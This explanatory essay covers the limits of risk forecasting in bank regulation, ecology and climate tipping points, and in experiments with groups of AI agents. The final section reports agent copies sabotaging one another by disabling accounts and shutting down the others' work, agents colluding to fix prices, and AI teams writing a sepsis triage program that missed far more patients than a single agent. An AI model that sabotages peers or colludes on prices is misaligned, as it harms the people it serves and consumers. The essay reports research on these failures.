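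DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 versions of mean-variance optimization, which sets each asset's share using estimates of return and risk. They tested each method on seven datasets, using data it had not been fitted to, and measured return relative to risk, the portfolio's value to a risk-averse investor, and the amount of trading required. No version was consistently better than equal shares. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that basic mean-variance optimization would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

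Average returns are especially hard to estimate. If a share's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, ten years of data leave a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 percentage points, in its average return. Optimization based on these estimates then puts the most money into shares whose past returns were high by chance. But in portfolios of many Chinese shares, optimization has done better than dividing the money equally, and the advantage remained after trading costs if investors could not bet on falling prices.

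*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021; first published by the Bank of England in 2014) tested simple rules on bank failures. The sample was 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all the world's banks with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed, counting those that survived only because governments rescued them.

The main comparison was between the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio, two measures of how much loss a bank can absorb. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but counts safer assets at less than their full value. Under the first Basel rules, for example, mortgages counted at half their value, so a bank with $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages had a leverage ratio of 4% but a risk-weighted ratio of 8%.

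For each measure, Aikman and colleagues found the threshold that best separated the failures from the survivors. They scored it as

0.5 × (false alarm rate − hit rate),

where the hit rate is the share of failed banks that it flagged and the false alarm rate is the share of survivors that it flagged. A perfect measure scores −0.5 and a useless one scores 0. The leverage ratio scored −0.20 and the risk-weighted ratio −0.11. With a threshold of about 4.15%, the leverage ratio flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived. At those rates, it would flag 57 of the 116 banks, of which 31 failed.

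Ignoring the risk weights therefore improved the warning, but the result depends on the sample. The thresholds came from the same banks they classified, so they would probably do worse in another crisis. The leverage ratio was also less informative for US banks, most likely because US regulators already required a minimum, which gives banks a reason to take risks the ratio doesn't measure. All the banks reported their risk-weighted ratios under the first Basel rules, which used only a few broad categories, so the test cannot show how the banks' own, more complex models would have done.

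Aikman and colleagues tested bank risk models in a simulation based on corporate bond default rates from 1920 to 2011. The internal-ratings approach, introduced in 2004 by the second Basel rules, sets a bank's required capital using the bank's own estimates of how often borrowers default. Losses should exceed that capital only once in 1,000 years. When the simulated bank estimated default rates from the previous five years, losses exceeded its capital ten times as often as that. After a few years with few defaults, the estimates and the required capital both fell, just before the next wave of defaults. When capital was set by either of two simpler sets of fixed weights, losses never exceeded it.

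The simpler rules did better partly because they required about 50% more capital. But the fixed weights based on credit ratings still did better after Aikman and colleagues scaled them to require the same average capital as the complex approach. The complex approach did best on the riskiest loans, where defaults are frequent enough to estimate, though it required two to three times as much capital for them. It also met its target for the whole portfolio when it used about 20 years of data.

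Combining the bank's model with a fixed floor worked well. The floor stopped each estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, which eliminated the excess losses on all but the riskiest loans. It also generally required less capital than the fixed weights based on credit ratings. The bank could no longer use a few good years to justify very low capital.

The simulation left out a serious weakness of simple rules. If all corporate loans require the same capital, a bank can earn more by keeping the risky ones and selling the safe ones. This was one reason regulators made the rules more complex. Trapanese (2022), in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and systemic risk*, argues for finding criteria to identify unnecessary complexity, rather than replacing overly complex rules with overly simple ones.

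### Which uses held up

Danielsson (2008), in *Blame the models*, defends using risk models to measure frequent small losses, as in a bank's internal risk management, but rejects using them for systemic crises. The evidence from finance supports this distinction. The models are most dependable when forecasters get frequent data, when losses don't depend mainly on rare extremes, and when the forecast doesn't change the behaviour it describes.

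When data are frequent, analysts can backtest a risk model by comparing its past forecasts with what then happened. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, losses should exceed a correct 99% value-at-risk estimate about ten times. If the true probability is 2% a day instead of 1%, losses will exceed the estimate about 20 times, which is enough to detect the error. By contrast, Danielsson and colleagues put the chance of a financial crisis in a typical rich country at 2.3% a year, or one in 43 years. At that rate, a single country would need more than 400 years of data to record ten crises. Pooling data from many countries adds less information than the number of crises suggests, because crises often hit many countries at once.

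Taleb classifies problems by how the payoff depends on the event and by how thick the tails of the probability distribution are. This explains why thick tails make risk models useless for some purposes but barely affect them for others.

| | Thin tails | Fat or unknown tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff depends only on whether the event happens** | Statistics work well | Errors about extremes do little harm |
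| **Payoff depends on how large the event is** | Statistics mostly work | Statistics can fail badly |

Taleb calls the bottom right box the "fourth quadrant" and advises people to reduce their exposure to it instead of trying to forecast within it. The choice of distribution hardly matters for a bet on whether tomorrow's loss will exceed two standard deviations, since the chance is one in 44 under the normal distribution and one in 49 under the fat-tailed one. Even the 99% VaR is only 13% higher under the fat-tailed distribution. But someone who has to pay the whole loss is in the fourth quadrant. A model can pass a backtest of its VaR and still be badly wrong about how large the losses will be on the worst days.

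Whether the forecast alters behaviour depends on who uses it. Danielsson and Shin consider it reasonable to treat risk as exogenous when traders hold diverse views and positions. When its VaR rises, a small trading desk can then cut its holdings without moving the market. But if a regulator makes the same VaR a binding limit for every large bank, the past prices used to calculate it no longer indicate what will happen when the limit binds, because the banks were not all selling at once when those prices were set.

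## Ecology: forecast limits and early-warning statistics

Unlike banks, plankton don't change their behaviour in response to risk forecasts, so ecologists can study the limits of prediction without that complication. Ecologists also have some unusually long records, and they can deliberately push a whole lake towards an abrupt change, whereas regulators can't do this to a banking system. They have measured how far ahead forecasts stay useful and tested early-warning statistics, which are measured properties of a system, such as rising variance, that should show when an abrupt change is near.

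### How far ahead forecasts hold

Finding a forecast horizon requires a measure of forecast quality and a threshold for acceptable quality. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, recommend that the people who will use the forecasts set that threshold, in discussion with the modellers, before anyone builds a model.

The best-known measurement comes from a plastic tank 45 cm wide. Researchers filled it with 90 litres of Baltic Sea water over a layer of sediment, kept the light and temperature steady, and counted ten groups of organisms twice a week. In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) analysed 2,319 days of this data, with 690 counts for each group. The populations fluctuated over several orders of magnitude, although conditions outside the food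 web hardly changed.

Benincà and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each group's numbers from its own past numbers and those of the groups directly linked to it in the food web. A few days ahead, its forecasts accounted for 70–90% of the variance in most groups. By 15 to 30 days, or 5 to 15 plankton generations, most of that accuracy was gone. Either chaos or random disturbances could cause this decay, so the researchers compared the network with the best linear model. The network did significantly better after only a few time steps, which points to chaos and not just noise. They also found pairs of similar moments in the record and measured how fast they diverged. The rate of divergence was nearly the same in all nine series they could test, averaging 0.057 per day.

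At that rate an error doubles every 12 days, so over 15 to 30 days it grows only 2.4 to 5.5 times. The forecasts must have been fairly rough from the start. Counting plankton ten times more precisely would extend the forecast horizon by about 40 days according to the formula, but only if the model were otherwise perfect. There was only one tank, so nobody knows whether a second would have behaved the same way.

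Petchey and colleagues reanalysed the tank data, set the threshold at 60% of the variance, and calculated a separate forecast horizon for each group. The smallest organisms all had short horizons, while the horizons of larger organisms varied widely. Groups with more feeding links tended to have shorter horizons, but this trend was not quite statistically significant.

The forecast horizon also depends on what is being predicted. In a simulation of competing species that could evolve, total biomass stayed predictable for longer than the numbers of a single species, perhaps because some populations grow when others shrink. Influenza epidemics are chaotic too, yet forecasters have predicted the timing of a peak up to seven weeks ahead.

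A forecast horizon can be a distance or a condition as well as a length of time. In North America, bird counts at one place predict the mix of species at places up to about 600 km away with a correlation of at least 0.7. Petchey and colleagues suggest that ecologists could also state limits as conditions, for example that a forecast holds for up to 5 °C of warming or for communities of up to six species. Similarly, an operator of software agents could state that a model holds for up to 200 agents, or only until the next update.

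In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) tested for chaos in 172 records of wild populations, each with 30 to 197 observations. Their most cautious method classified 34% of the records as chaotic. Six of those records had trends or nearly linear dynamics that might have misled the test, and removing them lowers the share to 30%. Chaos was most common in phytoplankton (81%) and zooplankton (77%) and least common in birds (18%) and mammals (16%). Nearly all the plankton records came from one location, but in separate data from three lakes the share for zooplankton was still 47%.

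The previous global survey had found chaos in only one of 634 records. Most earlier surveys used models in which a population's next size depends only on its present size, so they treated the effects of other species as noise. When Rogers and colleagues restricted their models in the same way, the share of records they classified as chaotic fell to about 10%.

Chaos is also harder to detect in short records. When the researchers cut the chaotic records to 30 observations, the test no longer detected chaos in 42% of them. In simulations, it missed 29% of chaotic series and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. If it made errors at the same rates on the real records, about 44% of them would actually be chaotic. Short forecasts are still worth making for chaotic populations, which were somewhat easier to predict one step ahead than the rest.

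### The northern cod assessment

Managers can make mistakes well inside the forecast horizon if their measurements are misleading. After Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles in 1977, it aimed to let fishers take about a fifth of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador each year, so every quota depended on an estimate of the stock's size. Government scientists based the estimate on past catches, research surveys and commercial trawlers' catch rates. For most of the 1980s, their assessments showed the stock growing.

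In 1989 a new assessment concluded that the fleet had been taking far more than the intended share. Meeting the original target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set 235,000. In July 1992, with the stock nearly gone, it closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The moratorium lasted until 2024. Scientists still dispute how much unusually cold water contributed to the final collapse.

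Trawler catch rates were a poor guide to the size of the cod stock because crews go where the fish are, and the remaining cod gathered in dense groups. As an invented example, suppose the catch rate is proportional to the number of fish raised to the power 0.3, but managers assume it is proportional to the number itself. They set each quota at a fifth of their estimate of the stock, starting with a quota of 20 units from a stock of 100. If the stock falls to 50, the catch rate falls by only 19%, so managers estimate 81 units and set a quota of 16, about a third of the real stock. If the stock falls to 10, they estimate 50 and set a quota of 10, which would take every fish.

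Some evidence against the assessments was available before the collapse. Inshore fishers complained of falling catches, research surveys were less encouraging than trawler data, and new assessments kept lowering the estimates for past years. Managers can calculate such revisions for any model that re-estimates the past, long before they know the true number of fish. If the revisions keep going in one direction, the latest estimate will probably need revising in the same direction.

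### Why a system may slow before it collapses

Early-warning statistics appeal to managers because they don't require a detailed model of the system. Most rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches some kinds of abrupt change.

Let x be a system's distance from equilibrium. In the simplest model,

dx = −kx dt + σ dW,

where k is the rate of recovery, σ is the strength of the disturbances, and dW stands for random shocks that are independent of one another. The shocks add σ² to the variance of x per unit of time, and recovery removes 2k times the variance. The two balance when

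variance = σ²/2k.

Over an interval Δt, recovery shrinks a deviation by a factor of exp(−kΔt) on average, so

correlation between successive measurements = exp(−kΔt).

This correlation is the lag-1 autocorrelation. Both quantities rise as k falls.

Suppose σ = 1 and someone measures the system once a day. If k falls from 1 to 0.25 a day, the variance rises from 0.5 to 2 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.78. The time a disturbance takes to halve rises from 17 hours to nearly three days.

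The recovery rate falls because the equilibrium itself is about to disappear. A standard example is

dX/dt = −b(X² − α),

where X is the state of the system, b sets the timescale and α represents outside conditions. The stable state is X = √α, the recovery rate near it is 2b√α, and both reach zero when α does. After that, the system has no stable state to return to and moves abruptly away.

Because k is proportional to the square root of α, most of the warning comes late. Suppose α falls steadily to zero over 100 years and k starts at 1 a day. After 50 years k is still 0.71, so the variance has risen by only 41% and the autocorrelation has risen from 0.37 to 0.49. After 90 years the variance is 3.2 times its original value. By the usual approximation for sampling error, an observer would need about 400 daily measurements at the start and 400 more at the halfway point to be reasonably sure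 that the autocorrelation had risen.

The statistics can also rise for reasons other than slowing. If k stays at 1 and σ doubles, the variance rises from 0.5 to 2, the same increase as in the example of slowing. The autocorrelation stays at 0.37, so checking it would show that the system has not slowed. But autocorrelation can also rise without slowing if the shocks become correlated, as when bad weather lasts longer.

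A lack of warning is weak evidence of safety, because slowing can also be present but hidden. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many variables, stable fluctuations can mask the one direction in which recovery is slowing. If an operator can measure only a total, and its stable part has a variance of 20, then a rise in the slowing part's variance from 0.5 to 2 increases the total variance by only 7%.

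### Tests in a lake and in beehives

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the theory on a whole lake. Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to prey on them. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then bred. As expected, the small fish hid and then declined, larger zooplankton became more common, and the algae began to fluctuate strongly. By August 2010 the lake resembled a neighbouring bass-dominated lake that the researchers had left alone for comparison.

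Researchers tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in a lake and each day calculated its variance and recovery rate from the previous 28 days. In 2009 and early 2010, the variance was often much higher than in a neighbouring lake. The recovery rate fell close to zero for several weeks in 2009. These signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

The warnings came after the change had begun but before it was complete, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it. They describe their conditions as ideal. They had a similar lake for comparison, measured chlorophyll as often as every five minutes, added predators slowly, and knew from earlier experiments what to expect. The result shows that warnings can occur in a real ecosystem, but a single lake is not enough to estimate how often they would be right.

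Studying other systems that collapsed does not answer that question either. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that looking only at collapsed systems biases the evidence, and they compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy. If ten of 1,000 equally stable populations die out through bad luck, each of the ten must have drifted far from its usual size just before the end, and that drift raises both variance and autocorrelation. Someone who examined only those ten would find "warnings" in most of them, though none had been losing stability.

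A fair test of early-warning statistics includes systems that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ten beehives in northern Italy. Beekeepers had treated five of them against a parasitic mite. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November 2018.

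Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later failed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. Proverbio and colleagues scored each statistic by how well its trend separated the two groups, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance** | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| **Autocorrelation** | 0.48 | 0.38 |
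| **Falling average temperature** | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain average scored best in both datasets, though scores from only ten hives are rough. Even at the best alarm threshold the researchers could find for it, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives with the 20-minute readings. With daily averages, it missed two of the untreated hives and still went off in all five healthy ones.

The bees' own dynamics explain part of the failure. In a standard model of a colony, Proverbio and colleagues raised the death rate of foraging bees almost to the level at which the colony collapses, and the recovery rate fell only from 0.078 to 0.056 a day. By the formulas above, that fall would raise the variance by 39% and the daily autocorrelation from about 0.92 to 0.95. In their simulations, a year of data was too little to detect the change reliably. They needed about 1,600 days at each of ten death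 rates, far longer than a beekeeper could wait. Hive temperature was also a poor proxy for the number of bees, and sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank.

Even a good statistic would give mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose one system in 200 will collapse in the coming year, and a warning occurs in 80% of those that will and 10% of those that won't. After a warning, the probability of collapse is

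(0.005 × 0.8)/(0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9%.

About 96% of the warnings would be false, but they could still be useful. In the hypothetical market for purchasing agents, a warning that raises the estimated probability of a cascade from 0.5% to 3.9% would take it past the 1% threshold and justify caps, though not a ban. Proverbio and colleagues similarly think that an unreliable alert a month in advance might help a beekeeper who can take preventive action.

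### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Some researchers have also used slowing to predict when a system will reach a tipping point. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, and its collapse would severely affect the surrounding climate. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea surface temperatures because direct measurements of the circulation don't go back far enough. Variance and autocorrelation rose above their earlier range in about 1970 and stayed there. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to the temperature record and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century.

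In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the Ditlevsens' method and two others on simulated data from a system that cannot tip. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date every time. A method that extrapolates the autocorrelation gave one in about three quarters of cases, and a third, which allows for correlated shocks, in about half. All three assume that a tipping point exists, so they cannot be used to show that there is one.

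Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' method to three temperature datasets, using three ways of inferring the circulation's strength from them. The estimated tipping dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and some calculations gave no date. Much of the spread came from how each dataset's compilers filled gaps in early measurements. Ships covered the ocean sparsely in the 19th century, and one way of filling the gaps smooths the early record, so variance seems to rise as coverage improves.

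After allowing for uncertainty in the data, Ben-Yami and colleagues still find a significant loss of stability in the Atlantic circulation. But the same uncertainty gives a range of tipping dates from 2050 to never. A government could reasonably watch the Atlantic more closely because of the loss of stability, but the range of dates is too wide for it to schedule anything.

A collapse might also come without the usual warning signs. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* examined various 300-year periods before a collapse in a detailed climate model and found no consistent rise in variance and autocorrelation.

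*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) gives several reasons why early-warning statistics could fail. The theory behind them assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep up. If conditions change fast, the system can lag so far behind its equilibrium that it crosses into another state while the old one is still stable. A large shock can also push it across. There may be several states it could move to, and slower recovery from disturbances doesn't by itself reveal which comes next. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, have produced four stable states, including one in which only the north survives and one in which only the south does. Climatologists also can't check their methods against earlier collapses caused by greenhouse gas emissions, because there haven't been any.

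Ecologists have a similar shortage of data. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that records are rarely long enough and of high enough quality, and cites a large survey of field data in which sharp thresholds were seldom detectable. Varied and adaptable ecosystems may instead change gradually, with no tipping point to warn of.

### Applying the statistics to markets and software

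Slowing is most likely to give a useful warning when conditions change gradually, the system keeps the same rules, and someone can measure the part that is losing stability. Markets of software agents often violate the first two conditions. An update can replace thousands of agents overnight, so a market could go from stable to unstable without passing through the stages in between. The agents may also respond to the warning. If an operator halted trading whenever the variance of orders rose, companies would have a reason to smooth their orders, which would lower the variance without making deliveries safer. In finance, variance may fall before a crisis, because banks' buying steadies prices while the banks borrow more.

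Short records are a less serious problem for software than for lakes. Precision depends less on the number of measurements than on how long they cover compared with the system's recovery time. If disturbances in a market fade over about ten minutes, an operator could collect 400 readings ten minutes apart in less than three days. This would measure the autocorrelation as precisely as more than a year of daily readings did in the earlier example. But the agents would have to stay the same throughout those three days, and again throughout the later comparison period.

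An operator can also measure recovery directly by placing a small batch of extra orders and timing how long deliveries take to return to normal. If recovery from the same batch takes twice as long after an update, the market is less able to absorb disturbances, regardless of its variance. Operators can learn little from a small test about a shock large enough to push the system into a different state, so they would need to try larger shocks on a copy of the system.

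### Signs of collapse and signs of a failing model

Evidence that a system is losing stability can appear without evidence that its risk model no longer applies, and vice versa. An update that made a market more stable could still make the old model's forecasts inaccurate. The cod assessments were wrong for years while the fishery was still landing large catches.

A failing model is usually easier to detect than an approaching collapse, because an operator can backtest the model. If 20 of 100 daily results fell outside a range that should contain 90% of them, the operator could stop relying on the model without knowing whether a collapse was coming.

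The responses also differ. If recovery is slowing, an operator can reduce the load on the system, for example by lowering spending caps. If the model is failing, the operator should also stop using its reassuring estimates to justify relaxing safeguards. After 1989, Canada had good reason to doubt any cod quota that left little room for further error in the assessment.

When a system slows as it approaches collapse, an operator who checks only the share of variance explained can conclude that a failing model is improving. In the earlier example, k falls from 1 to 0.25 a day. If the forecaster keeps using the old value, the share of variance that the one-day forecasts explain rises from 14% to 44%, because successive days now resemble each other more. Yet 31% of results fall outside the model's 90% range, instead of 10%.

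## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can restart a group of AI agents from an identical state, which they cannot do with a lake. They can then change a few words of the group's instructions and see whether it still does the same thing. They can also give the same job to a single agent instead of a group and compare the results. The agents in these experiments are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

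### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures they expect by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as when sellers fix prices.

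Experiments have produced all three. To test for miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The two trained models failed in 31 of 40, although each followed the rule it had learned.

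Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the other two failures in the company's Claude models. Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and didn't tell them about one another. With every model tried, the agents began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while with two older models most runs ended by force or never settled. In a separate pricing game, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched prices to the penny by watching public listings.

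These results show that each failure can occur, but they don't supply frequencies for a risk model, because the researchers chose situations where trouble was likely.

### Committees that drift apart

A regulator forecasting a group's decision needs to know whether small differences at the start will change it. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with committees of five agents. Each committee spent 20 rounds discussing a policy question with three options, then decided. The 12 questions covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In each round, every agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote its own and stated how strongly it favoured each option.

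For the main test, the researchers ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own hardware and removed all randomness, so running a committee again on the same text reproduced the discussion exactly. They prepared 20 versions of each question, including the original, that differed only in wording or formatting. In nearly all the scenarios, the committees' preferences moved further apart during the discussion, and the final decision often changed.

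Rewording the question still changed some decisions when the agents judged it once without talking to one another, though usually fewer than when they discussed it. Discussion mostly magnified a sensitivity that the single model already had.

Shimao and colleagues measure this with a divergence index. In each round, they average the agents' preferences within each committee and calculate D, the average distance between committees. The index is the slope of ln D over rounds 3 to 20. If D grows exponentially, the index estimates the growth rate λ in the forecast-horizon formula, and D doubles every ln 2/λ rounds.

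The values below come from a second test, which used one health question. The researchers gave commercial models the same text about 20 times, with the randomness set to zero. The output of such services still varies slightly between runs at that setting.

| | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| **Five copies of one model** | 0.022 (doubles in 31 rounds) | 0.054 (13 rounds) |
| **Five different models** | 0.095 (7 rounds) | 0.052 (13 rounds) |

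At the lowest rate, the gap grows by about half between rounds 3 and 20, and at the highest it grows fivefold. Mixing models made committees without roles much less stable but hardly affected committees with roles, so an operator can't predict the index just by counting sources of diversity.

Shimao and colleagues caution that a positive index does not prove chaos in the mathematical sense. With the commercial models, randomness alone could produce a positive index. If each round added a new random step to every committee's position, with no amplification, the gap would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and the index over rounds 3 to 20 would be about 0.05. Only the mixed committee without roles has an index clearly above that. The test without randomness is therefore better evidence of amplification, although its model is much weaker than those that companies now use as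 agents.

Shortening the agents' memory reduced the divergence. When each agent could read only the last three arguments instead of 15, the index fell in all four scenarios tested. It also fell in both scenarios tested with a memory of one argument. This fits the random games of Galla and Farmer, in which play settled more easily when players forgot quickly. An operator could shorten memory without forecasting anything, but nobody has yet checked whether doing so makes the committees' decisions worse.

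Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for where two discussions split. Their model always wrote the token with the highest score, so a slight disturbance could change the text when the top two scores were close. The researchers altered the model's internal state at selected tokens and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two scores were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where they were clearly separated.

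The researchers then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered passages. The wording stayed different in all 15 discussions, and three ended with a different decision. Because the researchers selected these cases, three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token changes the decision. Some of the disturbances were also far larger than any likely to happen by accident.

The experiments also did not include a single agent for comparison. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes similar behaviour in one model reasoning alone. Two nearly identical runs stay close while they produce the same tokens, then separate quickly after the first token that differs. This kind of sensitivity is therefore not unique to groups.

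### What stays predictable

A group's decisions may be unstable while other features of its behaviour are steady. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a task, running each of five models three times. They measured how far the meaning of the conversation moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten. The agents kept using new words but introduced few new ideas, and human discussions of matching topics on Reddit covered a wider range of ideas.

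The researchers tried 13 kinds of remedy, including more agents, a mixture of models and random interruptions. None reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 made one model's vocabulary 36 times as large but reduced its movement in meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. A single model talking to itself levelled off in the same way.

Kong and colleagues could partly predict from the first 50 rounds where the conversations would level off, with an average error of 0.06. But the final distances in the 15 runs had a standard deviation of 0.056, so someone who already knew the average might have done as well by guessing it every time. Only the general forecast, that a closed group of these models will explore a narrow range, is dependable. It is useful to a company hoping for original ideas, but not to a regulator who needs to know which policy a committee will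 choose.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) provides the best evidence that researchers can forecast the behavior of a large group of agents. Baumann and Starnini simulated social networks of 1,000 agents in which a few agents first shared a political post. Each of the others learned how many of its contacts had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too. Before running the simulations, the researchers questioned a single agent 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts sharing. From those answers alone, they calculated how far each post would spread and how many initial sharers it would need to reach at least half the network. The simulations closely matched the calculations.

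Forecasting worked only because the researchers measured the agent in its social setting. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Forecasts that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, which is a fifth in both cases, were wrong, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

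These agents were also unusually easy to forecast because they had no memory, answered only yes or no, and could not take back a post. A committee is harder to forecast because its members read one another's arguments, so a complete table of their responses would need an entry for every possible discussion.

When agents do argue, a simple formula may predict how their opinions change with one model and fail with another. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents discuss medical diagnoses over five rounds. In their formula, each agent moves towards its neighbour's opinion and towards a fixed belief of its own. They fitted the formula to some runs and used it to predict the changes in another. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average change. The formula scored 0.44 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.08 for Qwen3-32B and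 −0.94 for gpt-oss-20b. All three had scored above 0.6 on the runs used for fitting, so the failure was visible only on the run that was left out. An operator who replaces its agents' model needs to repeat that test.

It should also backtest forecasts of the whole group, not just of its members. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 recorded discussions among groups of 32 agents. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but the benefit for forecasts of the whole group depended on the conditions. A group forecast builds on its own earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate.

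### Teams compared with single agents

A group's results can change even when its members individually behave almost exactly as before. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete, and each agent's prompt contained a number. The agents in a group saw the same number in one condition and different numbers in the other, but the full set of prompts across the 24 groups was the same in both. Agents running on a model called Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to one option in the first condition and 158 in the second. Yet nine groups finished all eight jobs when the numbers differed, and none did when all members saw the same number.

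The cooling plant had the same problem, since separate tests of its pump and valve could not show whether they would fail together. Copies of one model are especially likely to act alike. In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of a program the same name. In another, agents sharing a computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

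*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigated why teams of AI agents often act less safely than a single agent running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the test data, 28 patients had it. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because that budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients.

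With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, a team of one manager and eight programmers caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent, missing about 16 more patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. An operator could not have forecast the gap on one task from the gap on the other, or from how capable the model was.

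Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across the models from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

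Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. A similar arrangement made consulting proposals more ethical. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently.

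*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the teams did worse in every setting. In the setting where users shared a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

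Each setting needed its own remedy. Adding a lead agent to direct the others helped with the computing budget. For group orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent check out rescued 47% of failed Opus 5 runs, barely more than the 46% rescued by rerunning them. Those runs failed because agents often checked out before reading their messages, and software that blocked checkout until they had read them rescued 73%.

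In a clinic with a full calendar, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Letting the agents message one another did not help, as Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time with messages and 81% without them.

Paliskara and colleagues point out that when a system arises on its own, nobody may be able to appoint a lead. They also note that groups of agents have already caused serious harm outside the laboratory, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

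### Measuring divergence before deployment

An operator could copy the committee test fairly easily by giving the group 20 harmless rewordings of the same case and comparing the decisions. If all 20 decisions matched, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar rewordings would change the decision.

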